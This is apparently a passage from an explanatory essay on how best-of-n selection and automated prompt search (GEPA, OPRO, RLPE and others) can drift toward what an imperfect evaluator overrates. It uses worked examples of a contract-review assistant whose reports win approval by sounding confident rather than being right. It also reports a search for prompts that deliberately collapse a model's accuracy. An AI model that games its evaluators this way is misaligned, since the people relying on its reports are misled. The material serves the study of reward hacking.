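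The limit of 2.77 nats also has a particular starting point, which is the history that would have followed from picking one of the 16 prompts at random. It isn't a limit on how far the assistant has moved from the prompt the company used last year. For any possible history h,

P_new(h)/P_old(h) = [P_new(h)/P_random(h)] × [P_random(h)/P_old(h)].

The first factor, which compares the team's choice with a random choice, is at most 16. The second, which compares a random candidate with the old prompt, has no upper limit. If the old prompt asked for a full list of departures from standard terms and all the new ones ask for a short summary, reports will become much shorter whichever one the team chooses. Adding the old prompt as a seventeenth candidate doesn't restore the limit, since any of the others may still beat it.

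Wahi points out that a cap on prompt length leaves a finite number of possible prompts but doesn't give a useful numerical limit on how differently the model may behave under them.

In many real cases, most of the change probably comes from whoever writes the candidates. If the prompt writers have spent a year in meetings with the legal department, they know what the reviewers like, so the candidates will already favor what the reviewers approve of before anyone scores them, and the number of candidates doesn't measure that effect.

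### Why repetition matters so much

When a team chooses repeatedly and starts each round from the last winner, the limit multiplies with each round. Ten rounds of keeping one in 16 allow a factor of 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, so the limit protects only against extraordinarily rare traits.

Beirami and colleagues prove a version of this for answers that a model writes in blocks. The program samples n versions of the first block, keeps the best, samples n continuations of it, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The KL bound grows in proportion to the number of blocks, so ten blocks with 16 samples each, or 160 samples in total, can move the output by up to 18.4 nats. A single choice would have the same limit only if the program compared roughly 250 million complete answers.

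A toy example shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose a prompt has ten slots, each slot can hold any of 16 phrases, and the reviewers have one favourite phrase for each slot. A random prompt contains all ten favourites about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. If the team writes 160 complete prompts at random and picks the best, its chance of getting all ten is at most about one in 7 billion. If it instead fills one slot at a time, trying 16 randomly drawn phrases in each and keeping the one that scores best, each favourite has a 64% chance of being drawn and kept. The finished prompt then has all ten favourites about 1.2% of the time and between six and seven on average, compared with fewer than one for a random prompt.

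This example relies on two generous assumptions. The first is that the reviewers respond to each phrase separately. If they approve of the phrases only when all ten appear together, the team has no basis for choosing in the early rounds, and the advantage disappears. The second is that each round builds on the prompt chosen in the previous one. If the team instead wrote 16 unrelated prompts in every round and kept the best overall, ten rounds would amount to one choice among 160, and the limit would be a factor of 160.

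### The breeder's equation

How much of a winner's advantage carries over into the next round is an old problem in animal breeding. Breeders use a simple formula for it, known as the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S.

The *selection differential*, S, is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation. The *response*, R, is how far their offspring exceed that average. The *heritability*, h², is the share of the parents' advantage that the offspring keep. If the sheep chosen for breeding grow a kilogram more wool than the flock average, and their offspring grow 0.3 kilograms more than that average, the heritability is 0.3.

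For prompts, the parent is a winning prompt and the offspring are rewritten versions of it. Suppose the contract team's 16 prompts average a 60% approval rate and the winner scores 75%. The team has a program write 16 new versions of the winner, and these average 66%. The selection differential is 15 percentage points and the response is 6, so the heritability is 6/15, or 0.4.

The other 9 points could have been lost through luck or through the rewriting. The winner may have come top partly because that batch of contracts suited it. In rewriting it, the program may have dropped the sentence that raised the score or separated two instructions that only helped together. The team can tell how much each cause contributed by running the unchanged winner on new contracts. If it scores 69%, luck accounts for 6 of the missing points and the rewriting for 3. More test contracts would help with luck,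 and gentler edits would help with damage from the rewriting.

The analogy with sheep is loose because genetic mutations occur regardless of whether they improve wool, whereas a language model's rewrites may well be directed at improving the prompt. Part of the response may therefore come from the rewriting itself rather than from picking a good parent. To check, the team can have the same program rewrite a random sample of the prompts the team would otherwise have discarded. If those gain 4 points, selection accounts for only 2 of the 6, and the heritability is closer to 0.13.

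The equation predicts one generation ahead and shouldn't be used to predict much further. Ten rounds at 6 points each would take the average approval rate from 60% to 120%, which is impossible. The response must shrink as scores approach the ceiling, and it often shrinks earlier because a team that keeps only one winner fills the next round with close variants of it. When the candidates are nearly the same, the best is barely better than the average, and S falls toward zero whatever the heritability is. The team can keep making gains only if its rewriting keeps producing real differences between candidates.

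### Comparing selection with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a score, also moves the model away from where it started, so it might be compared with best-of-n on one scale. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before results began to worsen by the standard the score was meant to track. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 candidates to move a model that far. By this measure, choosing among 16 prompts appears to move a system very little.

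But the same post warns that "not all nats are equal", and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) support this warning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimized the answers of GPT-3 models against a learned score, sometimes with best-of-n and sometimes with reinforcement learning. For the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the original, measured by KL divergence. Best-of-n searches close to the original model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the last step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

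Some of that movement does nothing to raise the score. A model may pick up new habits of wording that add nats of KL but don't affect its score. A very small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding almost no KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL works well for tracking a single method, but shouldn't be used to compare how much optimization different methods have done. When they compared the two methods by how far each had raised the score, the results were much more alike.

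Selection that moves a model by only a few nats can also outperform reinforcement learning. WebGPT was an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web. Picking the best of 64 answers moves the model by at most about 3.2 nats, but it outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggests that this may be partly because the best-of-64 system got to visit many more websites, so the two systems didn't use equal amounts of computing.

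With prompts, the two figures also measure different things. The 10 nats for reinforcement learning measure how far each answer has moved from those of the original model, whereas the 2.77 nats for choosing one prompt out of 16 cover the whole deployment history and are measured from a randomly picked candidate, which may itself behave very differently from the old default. Their ratio is therefore meaningless. A team that wants to know which method has changed its assistant more would do better to run the old and new versions on the same contracts and compare the reports.

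## When choosing by approval favours the evaluator's mistakes

The distance a system has moved doesn't tell us whether it has got better. That depends on which candidates the approval metric overrates. A candidate's *true quality* is how good it is by the standard that the metric is supposed to track. For a contract report, that might be whether it identifies the clauses that could really cost the company money. The *proxy gap* is the amount by which the metric overstates true quality. For a whole system, Wahi defines it as

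g = average score − average true quality,

which makes sense only if the two use the same scale. He suggests also reporting how much the gap has changed since before the optimization, because a metric may have been too generous from the start.

### When the score is quality plus noise

In the simplest case, a candidate's score is its quality plus an unrelated error. Suppose both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77, so the winner's score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50. To find its quality, we can use a formula that Gao and colleagues give for this case. With both means at zero, it is

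expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

The two variances are equal here, so the winner's quality averages half its score.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality if the selector made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Half of the apparent gain comes from the evaluator's error. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value. But quality still rises with every extra candidate, and this rather poor judge achieves 71% of the improvement that a perfect one would. Even if the error's variance were 4, so that only a fifth of the winner's score reflected quality, the best of 16 would still have a quality of 0.79.

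Testing the winning prompt on new contracts corrects for luck but not for the reviewers' taste. If the prompt won by luck, its score will fall to about 1.25. If it won because the reviewers like confident prose, the same reviewers will give it about 2.50 again, and the new test will seem to confirm the result.

### How more candidates can make the result worse

In that example, a higher score always indicates higher expected quality. For quality to fall, some of the highest-scoring candidates must be worse than those just below them. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* illustrates this with a system that has only five possible outputs and two imperfect metrics. (It is a single-author framework paper that reports no new experiments on language models, so the example shows what can happen and not how often it does.)

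| Output | Probability | True quality | Proxy A's score | Proxy B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is reliable on a, b and c, which make up 96% of what the system produces. Its serious mistakes are all on d and e. An output wins if it is among the candidates and none of them scores higher. With eight candidates, the probability that c wins is 0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸, or about 55%. Doing the same for each output and averaging gives the following.

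| Candidates | Average score under proxy A | True quality | Chance that the winner is d or e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 15% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 28% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 48% |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 93% |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 | over 99.9% |

The first few candidates help because they usually replace a worthless output with b or c. After the eighth, extra candidates mostly add chances to draw d or e. From 87 candidates onward, the winner is worse on average than an output picked at random, although its score has risen throughout.

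Checking the metric in advance might not have revealed this, because proxy A's average on a random sample of outputs is within 0.01 of the true average. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that best-of-n is vulnerable because a learned score can be accurate on typical outputs but not on the ones that selection returns.

### Harm near the starting point, and errors that do no harm

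Proxy B makes its mistake on the most common output, so true quality falls immediately, from 0.31 with one candidate to 0.18 with two and 0.05 with four, while the average score rises from 0.75 to 0.89. The contract team would be in this position if half of its draft reports were bland summaries and the reviewers liked those best. Even a small search would find the reviewers' weakness, because almost any handful of drafts would include a bland summary.

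A metric can also be badly wrong without making the team's choice worse. If the reviewers give every report 0.2 points too many, the proxy gap is 0.2 however many candidates the team compares, but the team still picks the best report. When a team is choosing between individual reports, any distortion that leaves their order unchanged has no effect on the choice.

Choosing by approval is less safe when the candidates are prompts, because the team then compares average scores. Suppose one prompt always produces reports of quality 0.6, while another produces reports of quality 1.0 half the time and 0.1 otherwise, averaging 0.55. If reviewers give each report a score equal to the square of its quality, they rank any two reports correctly. But the first prompt's average score is 0.36 and the second's is about 0.51, so the team keeps the second prompt even though its average quality is lower.

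### Approve-or-reject marks

When a judge only passes or fails each output, selection can't single out extreme scores. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) works out best-of-n's accuracy in this case. If a share p of the outputs is good, and the judge wrongly passes a share α of the bad ones and wrongly fails a share β of the good ones, then with many candidates the chance that the winner is good approaches

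p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

Suppose 30% of the reports are good, and the reviewers wrongly pass 20% of the bad ones and fail 10% of the good ones. The winner is good 30% of the time with one candidate, 58% with four and 66% with 16, and further candidates make almost no difference. This rate levels off without falling because the selector cannot distinguish between passed reports.

The contract team loses this protection when it chooses a prompt by its approval rate, because some prompts may make bad reports more likely to pass review. Suppose 80% of one prompt's reports are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Its approval rate is 74%. Only 60% of a second prompt's reports are good, but they all sound so confident that reviewers approve 95% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Its approval rate is 81%, so the team chooses the second prompt.

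### Curves measured against learned judges

The best-known measurements of this effect come from 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues. They needed far more quality ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so in place of human judges they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then picked the best of n answers by a small model's score and measured that answer's quality with the large model.

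Quality first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the change in quality closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted those for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both led to better results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

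By this formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. KL grows slowly with the number of candidates under best-of-n, so the decline is gradual. If quality peaked at 16 candidates, a team that used 64 would keep 90% of the peak gain, and it would need about 4,200 to lose all of it. A small overshoot therefore loses fairly little quality on this curve, which falls much more gently than the one for proxy A.

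Independent bell-curve noise can't explain the fall, as the first example showed. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Their experiment also treats the large model's verdicts as the truth, so it leaves out the error that arises when human judges prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want, as they sometimes do.

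Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version with a 70-billion-parameter judge as the standard, newer small models as proxies and up to 8,192 candidates. They varied the number of comparisons used for training, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best quality gain that selection could reach grew roughly with √(log M), which is very slow. (For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns.)

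They also proved a limit for a simplified model in which quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

quality gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit on quality. Once K exceeds the second term, only more comparisons can raise that limit, and searching harder can't.

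### Which curves are possible

Rising and then falling is only one possibility. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, rank all possible outputs by score and ask how true quality changes along the ranking. They distinguish four cases:

| As n grows, true quality... | Quality near the bottom of the ranking | Quality near the top |
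|---|---|---|
| keeps improving | rises with score, or is flat | rises with score, or is flat |
| improves, then declines | rises with score | falls as score rises |
| declines, then improves | falls as score rises | rises with score |
| declines from the start | falls as score rises, or is flat | falls as score rises, or is flat |

These conditions are a useful guide, but they aren't as general as the paper claims. According to its theorem, the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality. That is true only if quality switches between rising and falling at most once along the ranking. Suppose the only good reports are those between the 50th and 80th percentiles by score and those between the 99th and 99.9th. The chance of a good winner is 31% with one candidate and 41% with three, then drops to 16% with 15, climbs to 70% with 250 and falls to 5% with 3,000, so a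 team that stopped at the first decline would miss the higher peak.

The bottom of the ranking also matters less than the table implies. Under proxy B, adding a second candidate already makes the result worse, even though quality improves through the lower half of the ranking and collapses at the top, which looks like the second case. Best-of-n seldom returns a low-scoring output, so as n grows, the result depends on the top of the ranking. The winner of 16 comes from the top 5% of the ranking 56% of the time, and the winner of 50 does so 92% of the time.

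Khalaf and colleagues tested this with 60,000 answers that a small language model gave to one summarization prompt. They made the score equal to true quality for all but the top few percent of answers, where they reversed the relationship. That reversal was enough to make true quality fall after an initial rise.

### Rare errors of enormous size

Even an error unrelated to quality can cancel the benefit of selection if it is sometimes huge. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two quantities with heavy-tailed distributions is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

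*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to scores made up of quality plus independent error, selecting candidates that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the selected candidates falls back towards the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. Almost every top score then comes from a very large error, and because error is independent of quality, candidates with very large errors are no better or worse on average than the rest. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected candidates instead grows without limit.

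*Whether or Where?* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations of best-of-n with up to 512 candidates, whose quality was drawn from a bounded range. When the evaluator's errors followed a bell curve, the chosen candidate's quality kept rising as candidates were added. The simulations also used errors from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails when it has fewer "degrees of freedom". Quality then rose before falling at every setting from 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, but not at 30.

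Kwa and colleagues also show that a system trained under a KL penalty could, in principle, earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying very close to the original model, by very occasionally producing an output with an extremely high score. Best-of-n is less prone to this, since it can make an output at most n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the winner's score grows no faster than a power of log n. This limits how inflated the score can become, but doesn't ensure that any of the increase reflects better outputs.

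Heavy tails are probably not the contract team's main problem. An approval rate can't exceed 100%, so its errors can't be arbitrarily large. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed too. They suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues measured happened because error and quality are related, rather than because of heavy tails.

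*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses one way this can happen, in which wrong answers have more variable scores than right ones. Suppose half of all answers are right. Scores for right answers follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and scores for wrong answers follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Right answers score higher on average, but the picture changes at the top:

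| Answers scoring above | Share that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 6% |

The judge only has to be more erratic about bad work than about good work for this to happen, even without heavy tails. That difference seems quite likely when bad work can fail in many ways, some of which look impressive.

### What a limit on distance can guarantee

Since selection does its damage by favouring outputs that the metric overrates, it seems sensible to limit how far the system can move. Wahi gives an inequality for how much protection this provides. Suppose the metric's error on any single output always lies within a range of width M. If it is never more than 0.1 too low or 0.1 too high, M is 0.2. Then

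|g_new − g_old| ≤ M × √(KL/2),

where g_old and g_new are the proxy gaps before and after optimization.

The proof first uses the fact that the average error can change by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems assign to the same event. It then uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, to show that this distance is at most √(KL/2).

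Choosing the best of 16 outputs moves the system by at most 1.84 nats, so the gap can grow by at most 0.96 × M. If M is 0.2, the limit is 0.19, which is useful. But if the team knows only that score and quality both lie between 0 and 1, M could be as large as 2, and the limit of 1.92 rules out almost nothing. Even a tight limit on the gap doesn't guarantee that quality improves.

In the five-output example, distance predicts harm poorly. Choosing the best of eight under proxy A moves the system by 1.11 nats. The inequality allows the gap to grow by up to 0.75, but it grows by only 0.10, and true quality more than doubles. Choosing the best of two under proxy B moves the system by only 0.17 nats, yet the gap grows by 0.23, close to the limit of 0.27, and true quality falls by 42%.

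Wahi also gives a counterexample to the idea that a method that can move a system further is always riskier. A system produces three outputs with equal probability. All three are worthless, but the metric gives the second a score of 1. Each of two methods can either leave the system alone or make one particular change:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 (overrated) | Output 3 | KL from the start | Largest proxy gap the method can reach |
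|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | — |
| Method A's change | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.280 | 0.333 |
| Method B's change | 33.3% | 40% | 26.7% | 0.013 | 0.400 |

Method A can move the system about 20 times as far as Method B, but only away from the metric's mistake, so its gap is largest at the start. Method B moves the system slightly toward the mistake. True quality stays at zero throughout, so the example illustrates only the gap, not a decline in quality.

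If one method can produce every system that another can, its worst possible gap is at least as large. It may not do more damage in practice, though, because a search through a larger set of possibilities may never find the worst one. A narrow method also offers little safety if the metric's mistake is within its reach. In Wahi's calculations, a stand-in for prompt editing was deliberately restricted to shifting the five outputs' probabilities along one fixed direction, and only up to a limit. It still reduced true quality from 0.31 to 0.04 under proxy B.

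## How automated prompt search works

Many teams now leave much of their prompt writing to a program. In *automated prompt optimization*, a program writes, tests and keeps prompts to raise a score while the model's weights stay fixed. Most of these programs run some version of the same loop. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical one:

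1. Start with a basic prompt for the task.
2. Run it on a set of training examples.
3. Collect the examples it got wrong.
4. Show a language model the prompt and the failures, and ask for revised versions.
5. Run the revised versions on a separate validation set.
6. Keep the version that scores best and return to step 2.
7. After the last round (the third, in this case), run the surviving prompt on test data.

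The test data is a *holdout*, data kept out of the search and used to check its result. Without one, a team can easily overestimate what the search achieved. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) describes a search that used a fixed list of edits, such as shortening a prompt, adding examples or reordering its parts. On reasoning tasks, accuracy rose from 40% to 80% on the examples that guided the search, but only from 20% to 50% on the test set.

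### Four early methods

Four methods from 2022 and 2023 established most of the variations on this loop. APE repeatedly prompts a model to guess an instruction from examples of a task, then keeps the guess that scores best. OPRO also shows the model its earlier attempts and their scores, as *PRISM* (2026) explains. EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder use *evolutionary prompt search*, which keeps a population of prompts, alters or combines the better ones and repeats. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes EvoPrompt's two operations as crossover, which mixes existing prompts, and mutation, which alters one.

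| Method | What the program varies | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| APE | Whole instructions | The instruction with the best score |
| OPRO | Whole instructions, written with past results in view | A list of earlier instructions and their scores |
| EvoPrompt | Parts of existing prompts | A population of high-scoring prompts |
| Promptbreeder | Prompts, and the instructions for altering them | A population of high-scoring prompts |

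APE has an optional mode that repeats the search around the best candidate prompts. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Bohe Chen, 2026) reports that this mode stops helping within a few rounds and that APE leaves it off by default. Newer methods show the failures to the model that writes the prompts.

### How GEPA works

Several recent papers on prompt search use GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, as the method to beat. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems that may contain several prompts. In a question-answering system, for example, one prompt might write search queries while another summarizes the documents they return. The procedure counts its costs in *rollouts*, each of which is one run of the system on one example, including the scoring. It works as follows:

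1. Put the starting system in a pool and score it on every example in a selection set.
2. Choose a candidate from the pool, and choose one of its prompts to revise, taking the prompts in turn.
3. Run the candidate on three examples from a separate feedback set. Record its *trajectories*, which include its reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, and collect a score and written feedback for each.
4. Give all of this to a language model, along with the current prompt, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
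5. Run the revised system on the same three examples, and discard it unless its average score has improved.
6. If it has improved, add it to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.
7. When the rollouts run out, return the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

The written feedback in step 3 often comes from information that a scoring program would otherwise discard. For example, a program that tests code may produce a detailed error message before reducing the result to a zero. In GEPA's question-answering tests, the feedback listed the relevant documents the system hadn't yet found. People can also supply feedback by explaining their ratings. The standing instructions for step 4 tell the model to include all the "niche and domain specific factual information" it can find in the responses and feedback, because the system may not have access to that information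 later.

The candidate in step 2 isn't always the one with the best average. GEPA finds the highest score on each example in the selection set and keeps the candidates that achieve it on at least one. It then removes any candidate that another matches or beats on every example. This is the Pareto rule, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Suppose the contract team has three prompts and scores them on five contracts:

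| Prompt | Contract 1 | Contract 2 | Contract 3 | Contract 4 | Contract 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.44 |

Prompt C ties for the best score on contract 1, but A scores at least as well as C on every contract, so GEPA excludes C. A has the best score on four contracts and B on two, counting their tie on contract 5 for both. GEPA therefore revises A with probability 4/6 and B with probability 2/6. A program that always revised the prompt with the best average would never revise B, so its later prompts might lack whatever makes B work well on contract 4.

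This rule accounted for about half of GEPA's gain in one comparison. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points. When Agrawal and colleagues changed GEPA to always revise the best candidate, the gain fell to 6.1 points. The modified search tended to find one good idea early and then fail to improve on it in the remaining rollouts.

GEPA also has an optional merging step, which combines two candidates that share an ancestor but have improved different prompts. If one has a better query writer and the other a better summarizer, the merged system gets both. If both candidates have revised the same prompt, the merged system uses the version from the higher-scoring candidate. Merging raised the average score by about one point with GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, but lowered it by 2.5 points with Qwen3 8B. Merging wouldn't help the contract team,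 because its assistant has only one prompt.

### GEPA's results

The main comparison is with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of answers to the same question and adjusts the model's weights toward those that score above the group's average. In the final version of the paper, which Agrawal and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, GEPA outperforms GRPO by 6 percentage points on average and by up to 19, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. These are the test scores with Qwen3 8B:

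| Task | Unoptimized | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
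| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Versions of the paper differ on the size of the lead. The first reported an average lead of 10%, which matches the average across the four non-math tasks. GRPO won on AIME-2025 by 6 points and almost tied on LiveBench-Math, so including those two tasks lowers the average to 6 points. The abstract of a later version still gave the largest lead as 20%, although the table shows 19 points.

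The figure of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO ran for a fixed 24,000. IFBench is a rather odd task for comparing efficiency, because GEPA gained less than 2 points there and GRPO made the model slightly worse. Over complete searches, GEPA used about 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That is still a large reduction, and GEPA also works on models whose weights the developer can't change. All the GEPA runs on GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 and raised the model's average score from 53.0 to 65.2. When Bohe Chen reran the comparison, GEPA raised it from 50.2 to 61.1.

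Other tests have gone less well. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) started GEPA from a defective prompt on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (2026) covers 72 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, using six methods on four tasks. In 49% of the runs, the result was worse than with no optimization, though all six methods helped on one of the tasks.

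The search can also make a system worse if the score rewards failure. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA looked for prompts that described the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini fail on AIME-2025. GEPA found a prompt that mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy dropped from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the placeholder for the final answer instead of a number.

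### Blind selection and informed revision

GEPA combines two ways of improving prompts. In *blind selection*, the score only determines which prompts are kept, and the program that writes them gets no information about why some did better. In *informed revision*, the program reads an account of what raised or lowered the score and changes the prompt accordingly. Two recent papers each remove most of one of these and find that what remains still works surprisingly well.

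*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) keeps the feedback but drops the pool of candidates and the Pareto rule. A teacher model reads the current prompt's results, revises the prompt, and repeats. Chang and Chen report that this matches or beats GEPA with fewer rollouts, and that its advantage grows with a stronger teacher. In interactive games it was broadly competitive with GEPA, while GRPO did better on some tasks. They describe their results as preliminary.

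This seems to conflict with GEPA's own test, in which revising only the best candidate worked much worse. But that test used Qwen3 8B, a small model, and Chang and Chen suggest that elaborate search partly makes up for a teacher that reasons poorly. A weak teacher needs many attempts and some protection against dead ends, whereas a strong one may achieve most of the improvement by reading the failures carefully.

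Bohe Chen does roughly the opposite, keeping the selection and dropping the written feedback. A frozen model is given a few randomly chosen examples of the task and writes a prompt, and the program keeps the prompt if it scores better than the best so far. The examples show the model what the task is, but it is never given failures, explanations or any information about how its earlier prompts did.

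With GPT-4.1 mini, this simple method and GEPA both averaged 61.1 over six tasks, but the simple method used 55% fewer rollouts. GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA and nearly 5 points higher on LiveBench-Math, while the simple method scored higher on IFBench, HoVer and PUPA. These were single runs with different budgets, so they don't establish which method is better. Still, they suggest that trying prompts and keeping the best can produce much of the improvement people credit to clever revision.

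More rollouts don't always produce a better prompt, however. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the simple method's rollouts raised its validation score but lowered its test score. On IFBench with GPT-4.1 mini, the chosen prompt scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% in the test. Chen attributes such gaps to the winner's curse, but IFBench's test also uses kinds of instruction that don't appear in the training data, which probably explains some of the gap.

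How much blind selection can achieve depends on whether the scores reflect real differences between prompts. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, split the variation in prompts' scores into two parts. If each prompt produces M answers and a typical answer succeeds with probability p, then approximately

variance of the scores = variance of the prompts' true success rates + p(1 − p)/M.

The last term is luck. Suppose the contract team's prompts have true approval rates that vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If reviewers mark 25 reports per prompt, the true differences contribute a variance of 0.0025 and luck contributes 0.0096, so true differences account for only about a fifth of the variation in measured approval rates. With 100 reports per prompt, they account for about half.

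Scoring prompts on more varied examples reduces the effect of luck but can also shrink the true differences between prompts, because a prompt that helps with one question may hurt with another. Gao, Wang and colleagues found that prompt search with their small model did not improve AIME scores when they used all 30 questions from 2024. When they used only two questions on which prompts' scores differed a lot, the search produced a prompt that also helped on other reasoning tests.

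Written feedback can avoid both of these problems. One comment from a reviewer may provide more information than 25 approvals and rejections. Written feedback also isn't subject to the limit on how far a single choice among n candidates can increase a trait. Suppose only 1% of the prompts a writer would normally produce forbid the assistant to call a clause unclear. The best of 16 will probably lack that rule, even if reviewers would like it. But if a reviewer writes "stop telling me that clauses are unclear", nearly every revised prompt may include the rule before any are scored.

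Some methods pass the judge's preferences directly to the model that rewrites the prompts. In *PrefPO* (2026), a judge model compares the outputs of two prompts, and a second model rewrites the losing one. The second model's instructions include the judge's comments and tell it to address them. According to Distyl AI, the program then adds the new prompt to the pool and repeats the comparison. Neither model needs to have learned to seek approval, because the instructions state the goal each time.

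### Training the prompt writer

Developers can also train the model that writes the prompts, rewarding it for how well they perform. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) does this with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. The prompt writer reads ten questions that a second, frozen model has tried to answer, along with the answers and whether each was right. It then writes a prompt, and its reward is the frozen model's accuracy on those ten questions under that prompt. Training uses GRPO with groups of eight prompts, so an update makes a prompt more likely if it scored above its group's average.

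Training rewarded this prompt writer for producing prompts that the selector picks, so the reassuring argument about frozen proposers, which assumes no such reward, doesn't apply to it. The model that answers the questions is still frozen, so a developer could truthfully say the product runs on an unmodified model, even though its prompt came from a writer trained to produce prompts that score well.

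On Enigmata, a set of puzzles, the frozen model answered 52% of questions correctly with the trained writer's prompts, compared with 45% with prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and 41% with prompts by Claude Opus 5. The trained writer also led on a set of reasoning problems but fell well behind Claude Opus 5 on a planning benchmark. Singhal and colleagues trained the writer only to write prompts from scratch, yet it also improved existing prompts on Enigmata by 9.6 points, more than three times as much as either of the larger models.

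The rewards here came from programs that check answers rather than from human approval. If a company used its reviewers' marks as the reward, the writer might well learn habits that please reviewers in general and carry them into its next job. A frozen writer that only reads the reviewers' comments loses them when its context is cleared, leaving only the prompt it wrote.

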